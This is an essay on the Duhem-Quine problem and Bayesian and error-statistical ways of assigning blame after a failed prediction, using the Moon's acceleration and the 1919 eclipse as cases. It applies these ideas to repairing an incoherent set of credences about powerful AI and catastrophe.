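# The Duhem-Quine problem as a model for incoherent credences about AI risk

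## The Duhem-Quine problem and how incoherent credences resemble it

The Duhem-Quine problem is the difficulty of deciding what to blame when a scientific prediction fails. Scientists rarely derive a testable prediction from a theory alone. They combine the theory with auxiliary hypotheses, which are further assumptions about such things as the instruments, the surroundings and the forces at work. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the failure does not show which. The French physicist and philosopher of science Pierre Duhem described this problem in physics in the early twentieth century, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all beliefs in 1951.

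People who assign probabilities to their opinions can face a similar problem. A person may believe that powerful AI will probably arrive by 2050, that it would bring a substantial risk of catastrophe if it did, and that the overall risk of such a catastrophe is nonetheless small. Each opinion can seem sensible on its own, but the probabilities assigned to the three may together violate the laws of probability. At least one must then change, and those laws don't determine which. Work on the Duhem-Quine problem may help here, depending on how closely the two problems resemble each other.

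### What a failed prediction refutes

Write T for the theory, A for the auxiliary hypotheses taken together and O for the predicted result. The reasoning after a failure runs:

- If T and A are both true, O occurs.
- O does not occur.
- So T and A are not both true.

This conclusion allows T alone to be false, A alone to be false, or both to be false. The number of possibilities grows with the number of statements. If ten statements jointly entail a false prediction, deductive logic rules out only the case in which all ten are true, leaving 1,023 other combinations of truth and falsehood.

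A few hypotheses can be tested without auxiliary assumptions. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, gives the example of Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Enough observed positions off the ellipse would refute it directly. Newton's first law, that a body keeps its velocity unless an outside force acts on it, can't be refuted this way because a physicist can always attribute a body's acceleration to an undetected force.

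Duhem's best-known example concerns two theories of light. One took light to be a stream of particles and implied that it travels faster in water than in air. The other took it to be a wave and implied the reverse. Léon Foucault built an apparatus to compare the speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water. The physicist François Arago thought that this refuted the particle theory. Duhem disagreed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts. The prediction also depended on assumptions about how water and air act on the particles, so the experiment showed that Newton's optics was wrong as a system but not which part was wrong. Duhem even thought that physicists could have built a particle optics that agreed with Foucault's result if they had tried.

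Behind the example lies confirmation holism, the view that evidence bears on groups of hypotheses and not on single ones.

### Duhem's claim and Quine's

Duhem defended the thesis for physics but thought that physiology and some branches of chemistry escaped it. He also thought that scientists can use "good sense" (*bon sens*) to choose what to revise. By this he meant motives that do not come from logic but still properly direct a choice. Jean-Baptiste Biot, for example, had defended the particle theory with one new auxiliary hypothesis after another, but gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Logic did not compel him to, but Duhem judged that holding out longer would have been unreasonable.

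In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) extended the problem to all of a person's beliefs, which he pictured as one connected fabric that touches experience only at its edges. Suppose someone believes there are brick houses on Elm Street and then sees none. The easy revision is to give up that belief, but the person could keep it by claiming to have hallucinated, or by changing enough other beliefs. Quine held that any statement can be held true "come what may" and that "no statement is immune to revision". He included the laws of logic, citing a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, on which every statement is either true or not true.

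Gillies agrees with Duhem that a test involves only a limited group of assumptions, and with Quine that the group can include more kinds of statement than Duhem allowed. Astronomers use many assumptions to calculate a planet's orbit, but they don't need to assume that bees make honey from nectar. Duhem thought common sense made Euclid's geometry secure, yet Einstein revised it in his general theory of relativity.

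The more extreme reading of Quine is probably a mistake. He later called his 1951 statement of holism "needlessly strong" and spoke instead of clusters of sentences just large enough to imply something observable. Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, argues that Quine shifted his emphasis without changing his mind. On Verhaegh's reading, Quine denied only that there is a *logical* way to pick the false statement. He accepted that there are reasonable ways, and named two maxims that guide people in practice: keep the system simple, and disturb it as little as possible. He also admitted that nobody has a scale for measuring either simplicity or disturbance.

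Sometimes, though, logic alone is enough to show that T is false. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that the thesis assumes alternatives to A exist. If no replacement for A could combine with T to give the result that actually occurred, then T must be rejected. Quine replied in a 1962 letter that the thesis, as he had used it, was probably trivial, since he was willing to count even a change in the meaning of words as a way of saving a statement. This is a large concession, but the modest thesis that remains still raises the question of how to divide the blame between T and A.

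### What further information can do

Good sense does not answer that question very well. Duhem said that it requires impartiality, but an impartial person who knows only that T and A cannot both be true has no reason to prefer either. In *Duhem's problem revisited*, Dietrich and Honenberger (2018) press this objection and conclude that good sense either fails to guide action or lacks a justification. Duhem's own career also casts doubt on good sense. By Gillies's account, he picked the wrong side in almost every scientific controversy he entered, rejecting atoms, Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's relativity.

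Dietrich and Honenberger propose splitting the problem into a logical form and an epistemic form. The logical form contains only the facts that T and A together entail O and that O did not occur. It has no solution, because those facts don't distinguish T from A. The epistemic form adds whatever else the investigators know about T, A and the experiment, and it often has a solution. Dietrich and Honenberger review the best-known proposed solutions and find that they all use extra information. Bayesian solutions, for instance, use prior probabilities.

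A case from early genetics shows what the information can look like. In 1905 Lucien Cuénot crossed hybrid yellow mice. Mendel's theory predicted three yellow offspring for every one of another colour, but Cuénot got about 2.55 to one and could not breed a pure yellow mouse. He blamed the assumption that germ cells combine at random. Thomas Hunt Morgan blamed the assumption that each germ cell carries only one parental type. W. E. Castle and C. C. Little blamed the unstated assumption that all the offspring are equally likely to survive, and proposed that embryos with two yellow factors die. The ratio alone was not enough to decide among these explanations, but the litters were also smaller than normal, as expected if some embryos had died.

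Sometimes the information is numerical, as in an example that Dietrich and Honenberger take from the philosopher Elliott Sober. A researcher expects a cell to be stained, looks at it through one of two microscopes without knowing which, and sees an unstained cell. In earlier trials, stained cells looked unstained 6 times in 100 through the first microscope and 14 times in 100 through the second, while unstained cells looked unstained 98 or 99 times in 100. The observation is therefore about 16 times as probable if the cell is unstained as if it is stained with the first microscope, and about 7 times as probable with the second. It favours the second microscope over the first by a factor of at most 2.3. The failed prediction therefore counts heavily against one assumption in the bundle, that the cell is stained, and much less against any assumption about which microscope the researcher is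 using.

How far the researcher should then give up the hypothesis still depends on how sure they were of it at the start. Someone who started at 99 to 1 in favour of a stained cell, and knew that the first microscope was in use, would end at about 6 to 1 in favour. This dependence is Dietrich and Honenberger's main objection to Bayesian solutions, since they see only arbitrary ways to choose many of the inputs. They prefer piecemeal checking of the kind that the philosopher Deborah Mayo recommends, where a scientist may blame an auxiliary only if the claim that it is in error has passed a severe test, which the claim would very probably fail if it were false.

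### Three credences that do not fit together

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability between 0 and 1. A conditional probability, written P(C | A), is the probability of C on the supposition that A is true. It equals the probability that both are true divided by the probability of A, and from this follows the multiplication rule:

P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C | A)

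A set of credences is incoherent if it breaks the laws of probability. In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) give the example of a weather forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.4 to rain on the first day, 0.8 to rain on the second day if the first is wet, and 0.2 to rain on both days. The first two numbers imply 0.32 for both days, so the set is incoherent.

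Now take a person with these credences about AI:

- P(powerful AI by 2050) = 0.8
- P(catastrophe | powerful AI by 2050) = 0.2
- P(catastrophe) = 0.05

"Catastrophe" here means one that requires powerful AI by 2050, so its probability equals the probability of powerful AI *and* catastrophe. By the multiplication rule, that is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, but the person says 0.05.

Changing any one of the three numbers removes the conflict. So does moving all of them part of the way.

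| | Powerful AI | Catastrophe, given powerful AI | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Change the total | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Change the conditional | 0.8 | 0.0625 | 0.05 |
| Change the first credence | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Spread the change | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The last row is one of infinitely many possible rows. The first two columns can contain any two numbers between 0 and 1, as long as the third contains their product.

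These repairs have very different practical meanings. A person who raises the total now thinks AI catastrophe is about three times as likely. A person who lowers the conditional credence is now more optimistic about the safety of powerful AI, and a person who lowers the first credence now thinks such AI is less likely to arrive within the relevant period.

Quine's advice to disturb the system as little as possible can select a repair only after somebody has chosen a scale for measuring the change, and the laws of probability do not include one. Measured by subtraction, the smallest repair is to change the total, which moves by 0.11, while the conditional would have to move by 0.1375 and the first credence by 0.55. Measured by ratio, changing any one of the three alone requires the same factor, 3.2.

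Dropping the assumption that catastrophe requires powerful AI would not remove the conflict, though the assumption may look as open to blame as the unstated one about the survival of mouse embryos. Without it, the total would also have to cover catastrophes that come about in other ways, so it would be at least 0.16, which still conflicts with 0.05. Grünbaum's point that some members of a bundle cannot be what is wrong with it therefore applies here too. It can also apply to one of the credences. If the person had put the total at 0.3, keeping the assumption and the conditional credence of 0.2 would require a first credence of 1.5, which is impossible, so changing the first credence alone could not repair the set.

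Bets offer another way to see what is wrong with incoherence. Suppose that the person will trade, on either side, at any price that their own credences make fair. They do the following:

- They pay $16 for a ticket worth $20 if powerful AI arrives by 2050.
- They pay $20 for a ticket worth $100 if catastrophe occurs, with a refund if powerful AI does not arrive.
- They sell for $5 a ticket worth $100 if catastrophe occurs.

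If powerful AI does not arrive, the person loses the $16, gets the $20 back and keeps the $5, for a net loss of $11. If it arrives without catastrophe, they collect $20 on the first ticket, lose the $20 paid for the second and keep the $5, and again lose $11. If it arrives and catastrophe follows, the two $100 payments cancel, which leaves the same $11 loss. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015) uses the idea to define incoherence: a person is incoherent if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. Mahtani models this on the standard definition of logical inconsistency, on which a set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation makes them all true. An incoherent set of credences therefore resembles a refuted bundle of hypotheses fairly closely. In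 both cases the fault lies in the combination, and the $11 loss does not show which of the three prices was wrong.

### Which opinion has to give way

The statistician L. J. Savage, who did much to build the theory, recognized this gap in 1954. He wrote that probability theory can reveal an inconsistency in a person's opinions, but that there are usually many ways to remove it and the theory gives no guidance in choosing among them. Duhem said nearly the same about experiments. Savage's remark, which also appears in the revised edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972), is part of a discussion of shortcomings in the personalistic view of probability, the view he was defending.

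Philosophers of rationality have debated a related question, whether a requirement of coherence applies to a combination of attitudes or to a single one. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that the match is off if it is raining, but does not believe that the match is off. On a narrow-scope view, a person who holds the first two beliefs is required to believe that the match is off. On a wide-scope view, the person is required only to avoid the combination, and can also do so by giving up one of the first two beliefs. John Broome defended the wide-scope view in "Normative Requirements" (1999), and Niko Kolodny argued for narrow scope in "Why Be Rational?" (2005).

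The wide-scope view fits the three credences easily, since it forbids the combination of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05 without favoring any one repair. A simple narrow-scope rule, on which any two credences fix what the third must be, does badly. It requires the person to raise the total to 0.16, lower the conditional credence to 0.0625 and lower the first credence to 0.25. A person who obeyed all three requirements would have credences of 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.16. But 0.25 × 0.0625 is about 0.016, so the new set is also incoherent, and by a wider margin.

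Kolodny's position is subtler than that rule. He held that the direction of revision depends on what the person thinks of their own reasons. Someone who believes a claim, and also judges that the evidence for it is insufficient, should drop the belief. Keeping the belief and upgrading the evidence to match would not be a rational way out. Carried over to credences, this means that a person who regards 0.05 as a number they blurted out, and 0.8 and 0.2 as the product of careful thought, should change the 0.05. That seems right to me as a description of good practice—

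though it relies on a judgement about how well founded each credence is, and the laws of probability do not supply that judgement.

### How the parts correspond, and where they stop

| After a failed prediction | In an incoherent set of credences |
|---|---|
| A theory and its auxiliary hypotheses | The three credences |
| Deductive logic, which links the bundle to a prediction | The multiplication rule, which links 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.16 |
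| The predicted result does not occur | The person's stated total is 0.05 |
| The theory and the auxiliaries are not all true | The three credences cannot all stay as they are |
| Logic alone does not locate the error | The laws of probability alone do not locate it |
| Knowledge of the theory, the instruments and the surroundings can divide the blame | Knowledge of how the person reached each credence may do so |

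The last row matters most in practice. If it holds, Dietrich and Honenberger's distinction also applies to credences, so the problem can't be solved from the numbers alone but may be solvable with facts about where they came from. One such fact is second-order plausibility, the probability that a stated credence is the one the person's evidence supports.

The third row is the weakest. Theories of light had to adjust to Foucault's result, but the 0.05 is just another opinion, and there is no more reason to hold it fixed than the 0.8 or the 0.2. Calling it the "observation" would favour it without argument. The difference is one of degree, because experimental results also rest on assumptions and are sometimes wrong, but an experimenter who doubts a result can repeat the experiment. Asking a person for the same credence again is a poor substitute because, as Lindley and colleagues note, people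 tend to remember what they thought and answered the first time. A failed prediction also provides new information about the world, whereas a person who multiplies 0.8 by 0.2 learns only about their own opinions. Bayes' theorem tells people how to respond to new information, and it requires coherent credences to start from.

Credences also differ from hypotheses in not being true or false. When a prediction fails, at least one statement in the bundle is false. But a catastrophe would not make the 0.05 false, since unlikely events sometimes happen, and the absence of a catastrophe would not show that the number was right. A credence is most naturally called faulty when the person's evidence does not support it. Fault in this sense comes in degrees, and all three credences may be slightly faulty, so spreading the change across them is a more serious option than it usually is in science.

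Coherence is a weak requirement. A person who put powerful AI at 0.001, the conditional at 0.2 and the total at 0.0002 would be coherent, whatever the evidence. Lindley and colleagues distinguish coherence from accuracy and from calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster is badly calibrated if it rains on only half of the days to which they gave a 2/3 chance of rain, however coherent their credences are. Restoring coherence can even make a person's credences worse. Suppose the evidence supports 0.8 and 0.2 for the first two credences, so that only the total was wrong. Someone who restores coherence by cutting the first credence to 0.25 now has two wrong numbers, and has lost the inconsistency that might have alerted them.

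## The Moon's acceleration and Dorling's division of blame

Eighteenth-century astronomers compared ancient eclipse records with later observations and concluded that the Moon is very slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory of gravitation explains this through a gradual change in the shape of the Earth's orbit, and his figure agreed well with the observed one. In the mid-nineteenth century, John Couch Adams corrected a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, after which the theory accounted for only about half of the acceleration.

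The same observations that had supported Newton's theory now conflicted with it. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, regards this as an almost perfect controlled experiment on how scientists react to evidence. Astronomers had greeted Laplace's result as a triumph for Newton, but they treated Adams's as a minor embarrassment.

Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that nothing slowed the Earth's rotation enough to affect the calculation. They measured time by that rotation, so any slowing would make the Moon appear to speed up. Tidal friction could slow the rotation, and so could permanent winds or the building of mountains. Astronomers had found the hypothesis plausible before Adams's work, but afterwards they concluded that it was false.

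Jon Dorling, a philosopher of science who first analysed the lunar case in 1979, argued that the astronomers' response was close to what the laws of probability require. The response can look like special pleading, because they defended a refuted theory by blaming a disturbing cause that nobody had measured. Commentators had used episodes of this kind to argue that scientists are dogmatic.

### Bayes's theorem and the four combinations

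Bayes's theorem, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, relates the probability of a claim before a piece of evidence (the prior) to its probability afterwards (the posterior). It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9, and a probability of 0.6 to odds of 1.5. For a theory T and evidence E:

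posterior odds on T = prior odds on T × P(E | T) / P(E | not-T)

If the evidence is twice as probable when T is true as when T is false, the odds on T double.

Let T be Newton's theory, A the assumption that nothing disturbs the Earth's rotation enough to matter, and E the observed acceleration. Dorling assumes that T and A are independent before the evidence comes in, so that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. He then needs the probability of E under each combination of the two:

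- If T and A are both true, E cannot occur. Its probability is 0.
- If T is true and A is false, some poorly understood influence is at work and could have produced a discrepancy of almost any size. Dorling puts the chance of getting the right sign, and the right size to within 10%, at 1/20.
- If both are false, the chance is again 1/20, because the unknown influence swamps any difference between Newton's theory and its rivals.
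- If T is false and A is true, a rival theory has to produce the acceleration by itself.

Few rival theories could do that. Most of the serious ones had equations of motion that work equally well forwards and backwards in time, and such equations yield no long-term acceleration. Theories in which gravity travels at a finite speed do yield one, but Laplace had shown that it would be far too large unless gravity travelled vastly faster than light. Dorling estimates that a typical scientist of the period would have given 2% of the total probability of Newton's rivals to theories that produce an effect of roughly the right size. He multiplies this 2% by 1/20 because such a theory must also match the observed figure.

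The factor of 1/20 appears in every term except the one that is zero, so it cancels. What remains is the relative probability of the observation in each case. Dorling sets the prior of the theory at 0.9 and that of the auxiliary at 0.6, which gives:

| | Prior | Relative probability of E | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.897 |
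| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.003 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.100 |

Each row's posterior is its product divided by 0.4012, the sum of the products. Adding the posteriors where T is true gives the theory a probability of 0.897, barely below its prior of 0.9. Adding those where A is true gives the auxiliary a probability of 0.003, down from 0.6.

The general result is shorter in odds. Write r for the share of the rivals' probability that belongs to theories able to explain the observation, here 0.02. After the factor of 1/20 has cancelled, the probability of E is P(not-A) if T is true and r × P(A) + P(not-A) if T is false. Dividing both by P(not-A) gives the first formula below, and the same steps with T and A exchanged give the second:

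posterior odds on T = prior odds on T / (1 + r × prior odds on A)

posterior odds on A = prior odds on A × r × P(not-T)

With Dorling's numbers, the odds on the theory fall from 9 to 9/1.03, or about 8.7. The odds on the auxiliary fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.003.

The same inputs explain the enthusiasm over Laplace's calculation. If it had been right, T and A together would have implied the observation, so the top row would contain a probability of 1 while the other rows kept their factors of 1/20. The odds on Newton's theory would then have risen from 9 to about 270. A scientist with these credences should therefore have been very impressed by the success and almost unmoved by the failure.

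### Why the auxiliary loses even when it starts out stronger

The auxiliary takes most of the blame even when it starts out more probable than the theory. If we swap the priors, so that the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory ends at 0.56 and the auxiliary at 0.067. If they start at 0.9 and 0.99, they end at 0.75 and 0.165. Dorling himself had thought that the auxiliary's lower prior mattered a good deal, until he looked at the calculation more closely.

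The fall from 0.9 to 0.75 is worse than it looks, because the odds on the theory drop from 9 to 1 to about 3 to 1. Dorling warns that the usual probability scale can mislead in this way. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 looks slight and a fall from 0.75 to 0.25 looks drastic, but both triple the probability that the hypothesis is false. Even so, the odds on the auxiliary fall far more than the odds on the theory, by a factor of 500.

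The two formulas explain the pattern. How much the odds on a hypothesis shrink depends on r and on the prior of the other hypothesis, not on its own prior. Confidence in Newton's theory directly lowers the odds on the auxiliary, because if the theory is true the auxiliary must be false. Confidence in the auxiliary lowers the odds on the theory only to the extent that some rival could explain the Moon's motion, and hardly any could.

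Dorling concludes that it is "quite wrong" to expect the most probable hypothesis in a refuted group to generally lose the least probability. The loss depends far more on how well the alternatives to each hypothesis explain the evidence. People who summarize the Bayesian solution as "blame whatever was least plausible" have therefore misread it.

That rule does hold in one important case, the crucial experiment, in which scientists test a theory against its main rival and the rival predicts the result that occurs. Then r is about 1. The result multiplies the odds on the theory by P(not-A) and the odds on the auxiliary by P(not-T), so the less probable hypothesis loses more. Putting different values of r into Dorling's formulas shows how the division of blame changes. Each cell gives the posterior of the theory and then that of the auxiliary.

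| Priors of theory and auxiliary | 2% of rivals explain E | 10% explain it | All explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.897, 0.003 | 0.887, 0.015 | 0.783, 0.130 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.560, 0.067 | 0.441, 0.265 | 0.130, 0.783 |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.751, 0.165 | 0.452, 0.497 | 0.083, 0.908 |

In the bottom row the priors never change, but the theory ends up probable at one end and nearly dead at the other.

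Dorling uses the right-hand side of this range to explain why a defence that was reasonable for Newtonians is usually unreasonable in the social sciences. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, but they rose. A Marxist could blame an auxiliary, such as the assumption that workers had little power within the system. But almost every rival theory led people to expect rising living standards anyway, so r was close to 1. Marx must also have been nearly certain of the auxiliary, since he could not have predicted the revolution without it. This puts his theory in the bottom right cell, where it collapses. Dorling makes the same argument about Freud, who inferred from a dream that a patient had witnessed a particular scene between his parents in early childhood. The parents denied it. A Freudian could suppose that they had repressed the memory, but anyone would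 expect a denial if Freud's theory is false and the parents are honest.

The contrast is between questions with few good rival answers and questions with many, and physics has both. In physics, a failed prediction can also *raise* the probability of a theory. Dorling's example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The effect appeared, but its size differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists found no fault in the simple calculation and no disturbing influence, so they attributed the discrepancy to an unknown cause. But without the currents there was hardly any reason to expect an effect even close to that size, so the result favoured the theory. Relativistic quantum mechanics later supplied the missing factor. The formulas above do not cover this case, because they assume that if the auxiliary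 is false, T and its rivals explain the evidence equally well.

Michael Strevens has criticised Dorling for not separating the effect of the refutation itself from the other effects of the evidence, but the warning against assigning blame by prior plausibility alone also applies to credences. The person in the earlier example gives powerful AI a probability of 0.8, catastrophe given powerful AI 0.2, and catastrophe 0.05. The counterpart of a prior here is the second-order plausibility of each credence. This alone shouldn't decide which credence to change, because the size and direction of the conflict are also evidence. If the total credence in catastrophe is wrong, it is about three times too low, and if the conditional credence is wrong, it is about three times too high.

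Suppose the probability that only the total is faulty is 0.2, and the probability that only the conditional credence is faulty is 0.3. Suppose also that 30% of faulty totals are too low by about this much, while only 2% of faulty conditional credences are too high by about this much. The products are 0.06 and 0.006, so the total is ten times as likely to be the faulty one, although it was initially the more trusted of the two. These figures are invented, and finding real ones would take research into the mistakes people make.

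### Mayo's objection

Deborah Mayo, whose severe tests are the main non-Bayesian approach to the problem, objects in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (Mayo 1996) that Dorling has solved a "homework problem". Given an episode in which scientists blamed an auxiliary, the Bayesian finds probabilities that yield the same verdict. Mayo does not dispute Dorling's arithmetic, but in her view Duhem's problem of which hypothesis scientists *ought* to blame "returns as the problem of justifying the correctness of the probabilities".

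She makes the point by describing the lunar case without probabilities. There is a lot of evidence for the theory and little either way about the auxiliary, and only the auxiliary being false would plausibly explain the observation. Anyone who accepted all this would suspect the auxiliary. The Bayesian version adds "the scientist believes that" to each statement but leaves out whether the scientist has good grounds for believing it.

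Mayo adds that a scientist who exchanges the roles of T and A throughout the calculation will keep the auxiliary and reject Newton. This is true, but exchanging only the priors is not enough, as Dorling's second set of numbers shows. The scientist must also think that nearly all of Newton's rivals predict the acceleration and that disturbances to the Earth's rotation would hardly ever produce it. Nineteenth-century astronomers could check the first of these claims, at least for the rivals they knew, by working out what those theories imply. Mayo's objection therefore has less force against this input, which affects the result most, than against the priors.

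She is also suspicious of the 0.9 prior for Newton's theory. The philosopher Abner Shimony recommended giving proposed hypotheses fairly low priors, to leave room for ones that nobody has thought of, and Dorling leaves only 0.1 for all alternatives to Newton combined. But the blame would still fall mainly on the auxiliary if the prior were much lower. If the theory starts at 0.3 and the other inputs stay the same, it ends at 0.294, and the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to 0.02.

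### Testing the auxiliary separately

Mayo's alternative, which she calls error statistics, assigns probabilities to the mistakes a testing procedure might make, not to hypotheses. *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (Mayo 1997) illustrates it with a study of whether some exposure causes lung cancer. Suppose the exposed group has more cases than the control group, by a margin that would arise only 1% of the time if the exposure were harmless. The hypothesis that the exposure is harmful has then passed a severe test, because if it were false, the study would very probably have found a smaller margin.

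If the groups have the same rate of lung cancer, a researcher who still believes in the danger might search the data for an excuse, such as that the exposed group took more vitamins. The hypothesis that the exposure is harmful but the vitamins protected the group fits the data as well as any hypothesis could. But such a search would probably turn up some excuse even if the exposure were harmless, so the test was not severe. This describes well what makes a rescue *ad hoc*, which depends on how the researcher arrived at the hypothesis as well as on how well it fits the data.

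The method addresses Duhem's problem by letting scientists investigate an auxiliary hypothesis without first deciding what they think of the theory. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot take a patient apart like a watch and has to judge from effects on the whole body. Mayo accepts the comparison and points out that a doctor can test for strep throat without listing every other illness that would explain the symptoms.

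Her main historical example is the solar eclipse of 1919. Observers measured how far starlight bends as it passes the Sun and found roughly the amount Einstein had predicted, about twice the Newtonian amount. Defenders of Newton proposed other causes for the result. Anderson, for example, suggested that air cooled by the Moon's shadow had acted as a lens. Critics replied that this would have required a large drop in temperature that nobody had observed, and that the effect would have been much too small anyway. Such arguments went on for about three years and were about the proposed causes, not anybody's confidence in Newton.

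Sir Oliver Lodge shows why that matters. He was a physicist and spiritualist who believed that the ether, the medium thought to carry light, let him communicate with his dead son. He probably believed in a Newtonian ether strongly enough for Dorling's formulas to make him almost certain that something other than Einstein's gravity had bent the light. His colleagues asked whether the causes he proposed could produce the effect, and did not count his certainty as evidence.

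Einstein's supporters also had to explain away a result from the same eclipse, because one telescope at Sobral in Brazil had produced the Newtonian value. They said that the Sun's heat had distorted its mirror. Dorling thinks they were right, even though they had no direct evidence of distortion at the time. A distorted mirror could easily have shifted the images towards the Newtonian value, and nobody could think of a fault that would have shifted the other telescope's images towards Einstein's. But Mayo quotes expedition notes from the morning after the eclipse that record a serious change of focus and attribute it to the heating of the mirror. The case for blaming the mirror was therefore better than Dorling supposed, and it rested on the kind of separate check that Mayo recommends. A Bayesian can include the notes, which lower the probability that the telescope was working properly, but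 Bayes's theorem does not tell anyone to check the focus.

Mayo's approach is harder to apply to the Moon. She distinguishes having positive grounds to think the auxiliary false from merely lacking grounds to think it true. She argues that Adams's correction showed at most that astronomers lacked grounds to think it true. The correction stopped them from condemning Newton, but it did not show that tidal friction was responsible, and a posterior of 0.003 for the auxiliary greatly overstates what they had learned.

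This is sensible advice about what to publish in a journal, but someone with credences in both hypotheses cannot follow it. T and A cannot both be true, so their probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. An astronomer who still gives Newton's theory 0.897 after Adams's result must give the auxiliary 0.103 or less, whatever independent tests of tidal friction have been done. Mayo can suspend judgement about the auxiliary because she assigns no probability to either hypothesis. A forecaster who has stated three incoherent credences can likewise withdraw one without replacing it, but anyone who needs all three must decide how to divide the blame before the separate tests are done.

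### The personalist reply

Dorling's view is a form of personalism, on which probabilities are a person's own degrees of belief and the laws of probability only keep them consistent with each other. Howson (1997), in *A Logic of Induction*, defends personalism against Mayo by dividing her objection in two. He says that when personalism is used to describe a historical case, the priors are meant to represent what the people involved actually believed, so the Bayesian is not free to choose whichever numbers give the desired answer. He admits that personalism places no limits on priors when it is used as a standard of good reasoning, but he denies that this is a serious fault, because deductive logic does not supply true premises either and nobody considers it useless for that reason.

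Howson accepts that a Bayesian could consistently doubt that a bomb brought down Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, despite overwhelming evidence, and he pleads "guilty as charged" to being unable to prove such a person irrational. He argues that evidence never settles a claim of this kind completely, so reasonable doubt is always possible.

He also argues that error probabilities are the wrong quantity for judging whether a hypothesis is true. Suppose 999 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test always clears the healthy but also wrongly clears 5% of the sick. Although these error rates are low, a randomly chosen person whom the test clears has only about a 2% chance of being healthy, because so few people are healthy.

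Mayo's *Response to Howson and Laudan* (1997) changes the example to a student, Mary, who comes from a group in which 999 in 1,000 are not ready for college. Students who are ready always pass an admissions test, and those who are not pass 5% of the time. Mary passes, and Howson's method still gives a probability of about 0.98 that she is not ready. If she had failed, the probability would have been 1. Mary had no chance to show that she was ready, so on Mayo's view her passing is no evidence that she isn't.

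Both are partly right. It would be foolish to bet on whether Mary is ready without considering the group she comes from. But her result plainly counts in her favour, and the Bayesian calculation reflects this by raising the probability that she is ready from 0.001 to about 0.02. The example still helps Howson less than he thinks, because its prior is a known frequency in a population, and Newton's theory was not drawn at random from a population of theories in which 90% are true. A prior based on frequencies may be easier to justify for credences, since researchers can at least count how often people's estimates of a certain kind turn out to be badly founded.

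Mayo's remaining complaint is that a posterior measures how strongly somebody believes a hypothesis, when she wants to know whether the belief is warranted. Howson's reply does not answer this, because he has already conceded that the theory cannot show that its inputs are warranted. His defence does at least show that anyone who accepts Dorling's inputs and rejects Dorling's conclusion is incoherent, so critics have to say which input they reject. Mayo's own solution is also open to doubt. *Error statistics and Duhem's problem* (2000), a response to her programme, starts from the view that no one has a well-developed solution, and treats hers as only a purported one.

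The descriptive half of the reply has a different problem, because nobody knows what the astronomers' credences were. Dorling calls his figures best guesses, and the abstract of his 1979 paper, listed on PhilArchive, describes the example as "quasi-historical". He answers that the result survives reasonable changes to these figures. He thinks scientists' credence in the auxiliary ranged from a little below one half to about 0.99, and that his qualitative conclusion holds over the whole range.

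That is correct for someone who starts with a credence of 0.9 in Newton's theory. It is an achievement, because people who disagree widely about tidal friction can still agree on where to put the blame. But Dorling also allows that some scientists may have given the theory only 0.6, and he never combines this with the highest value for the auxiliary. That combination would lower credence in the theory to 0.33 and in the auxiliary to 0.44. The odds on the auxiliary still shrink much more, but this scientist ends up doubting both hypotheses, and doubts Newton's theory more than the auxiliary.

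The 2% is a greater worry. Dorling believes it is, if anything, too high, and his reasons are good for the theories that astronomers knew about. But it also has to cover theories that nobody had yet thought of. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Mayo quotes, called the probability of evidence on all such alternatives "utterly intractable", since estimating it would require predicting the future course of science. A scientist who began with 0.9 for the theory and 0.99 for the auxiliary, and who thought the right figure was 10% rather than 2%, would end with the theory at 0.45 and the auxiliary at 0.50, and could not say which to blame.

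## Uranus, Mercury and Strevens's rule for a bare refutation

Uranus and Mercury show how much theories that nobody has yet thought of can matter when dividing blame for a failed prediction. Uranus, and later Mercury, strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet both times, correctly for Uranus but wrongly for Mercury.

### Neptune

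William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and astronomers could not make its orbit fit the theory. By the 1840s they had several explanations. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, quote Le Verrier's list: resistance from the ether, a large satellite, an unknown planet, or a law of gravitation that becomes less exact so far from the Sun. Le Verrier complained that people were following their imagination and offering no arguments.

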